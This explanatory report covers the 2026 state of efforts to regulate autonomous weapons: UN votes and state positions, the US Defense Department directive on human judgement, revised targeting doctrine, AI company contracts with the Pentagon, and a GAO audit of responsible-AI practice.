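Support for a treaty had grown during the year. Varella counted more than 40 states in favour of negotiating from the draft when the March session began and over 70 when it ended. By November nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules. Austria argued for them on the grounds that people must always remain in control and that, without common rules, each state would interpret the law in its own way. Others argue that IHL leaves gaps in accountability because it places obligations on states and people, while the weapon selects the target.

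The General Assembly has produced larger majorities. No state has a veto there, whereas the CCW, which has 128 member states, works by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to four, and a year later it adopted another by 166 to three. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. According to the ICRC, it called for the negotiation of an instrument. These resolutions are not binding, and supporting the 2026 resolution does not necessarily mean supporting a binding treaty, since "an instrument" could be a political declaration.

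Russia told the preparatory meeting that international law already applies fully to these weapons, that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that the weapons can even reduce harm to civilians. It called human control an important part of complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose the form that control takes. The United States rejected the phrase "human control" in March, but accepting the phrase on Russia's terms may not constrain a state any more than rejecting it.

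The United States also argues that existing law is sufficient. In a 2018 working paper for the same talks, it argued that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and situation. That is a fair point about a gun that has seconds to stop a missile, but it is a better argument for rules that vary with context than for having no new rules. Israel also opposed binding commitments, and at earlier meetings in Geneva it cited military and humanitarian advantages of autonomous weapons. China took a middle position at the preparatory meeting, supporting the continuous development of rules but insisting on consensus.

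The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating a treaty immediately. It wants one mainly because it is difficult to predict and limit what autonomous weapons will do, which makes the rules protecting civilians hard to follow, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The treaty it wants would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons as well as those that target people. Most fixed-rule weapons in service could probably stay in use under such a treaty if their owners kept them to narrow tasks against military objects. The UN human rights office was also concerned that armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain weapons that target people. A treaty would not bind criminals, but if fewer states made such weapons, there would be fewer for criminals to buy or copy.

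### American policy on human judgement

The United States has had its own standard for more than a decade. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders may exercise that judgment by choosing where and when to switch a weapon on, and a person does not have to approve each attack.

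The directive does not define "appropriate". A bill approved by a Senate panel would define it, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take over manually through a fail-safe mechanism. The weapon would also have to supply adequate monitoring data and record how it selected its targets. These requirements cover most of what a person needs to stop a weapon that an enemy has fooled, but they cannot guarantee enough time to act, which depends on how the force uses the weapon.

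The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 points towards less direct human involvement. In current practice, it says, a human initiates actions, but it envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Automation bias does the most damage when a person only monitors, because an inattentive supervisor lets the attack go ahead, whereas inattention usually delays an attack that a person has to start. The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

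The wording of such policies also affects private contracts. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. Its rival OpenAI then reached an agreement with the Pentagon. The reported contract, as quoted by Varella, bars using OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But the directive requires appropriate human judgement and does not call this "human control". How much the contract forbids may depend on whether the two mean the same thing, which the United States disputed in Geneva.

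The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set the 90-day deadline for updating the directive and required the Pentagon to review it every year to account for rapid changes in AI. The update should ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. A week after the President signed the memorandum on 5 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense about the risks of a hasty revision. He asked how the Pentagon would protect soldiers and allies if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

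The deadline fell on 3 September. By early December there seemed to be no public report that the Pentagon had issued the update. It may have done so without an announcement, as it did when it revised its targeting doctrine in April. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the latest public statement of American policy.

The Pentagon is reorganising to field more of these weapons. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin initial operations. The command is supposed to make adaptation routine and build cheap unmanned systems quickly. This could shorten the time a weapon stays vulnerable after an enemy finds a countermeasure, provided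 testing keeps up.

An audit in October gives some reason to doubt that it will. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and four reported requirements that did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

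Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, though ten projects are a small sample and some were at an early stage. Without monitoring, the Pentagon could not learn that an enemy had fooled a weapon until it saw the damage, and engineers could not start correcting the rules before then.
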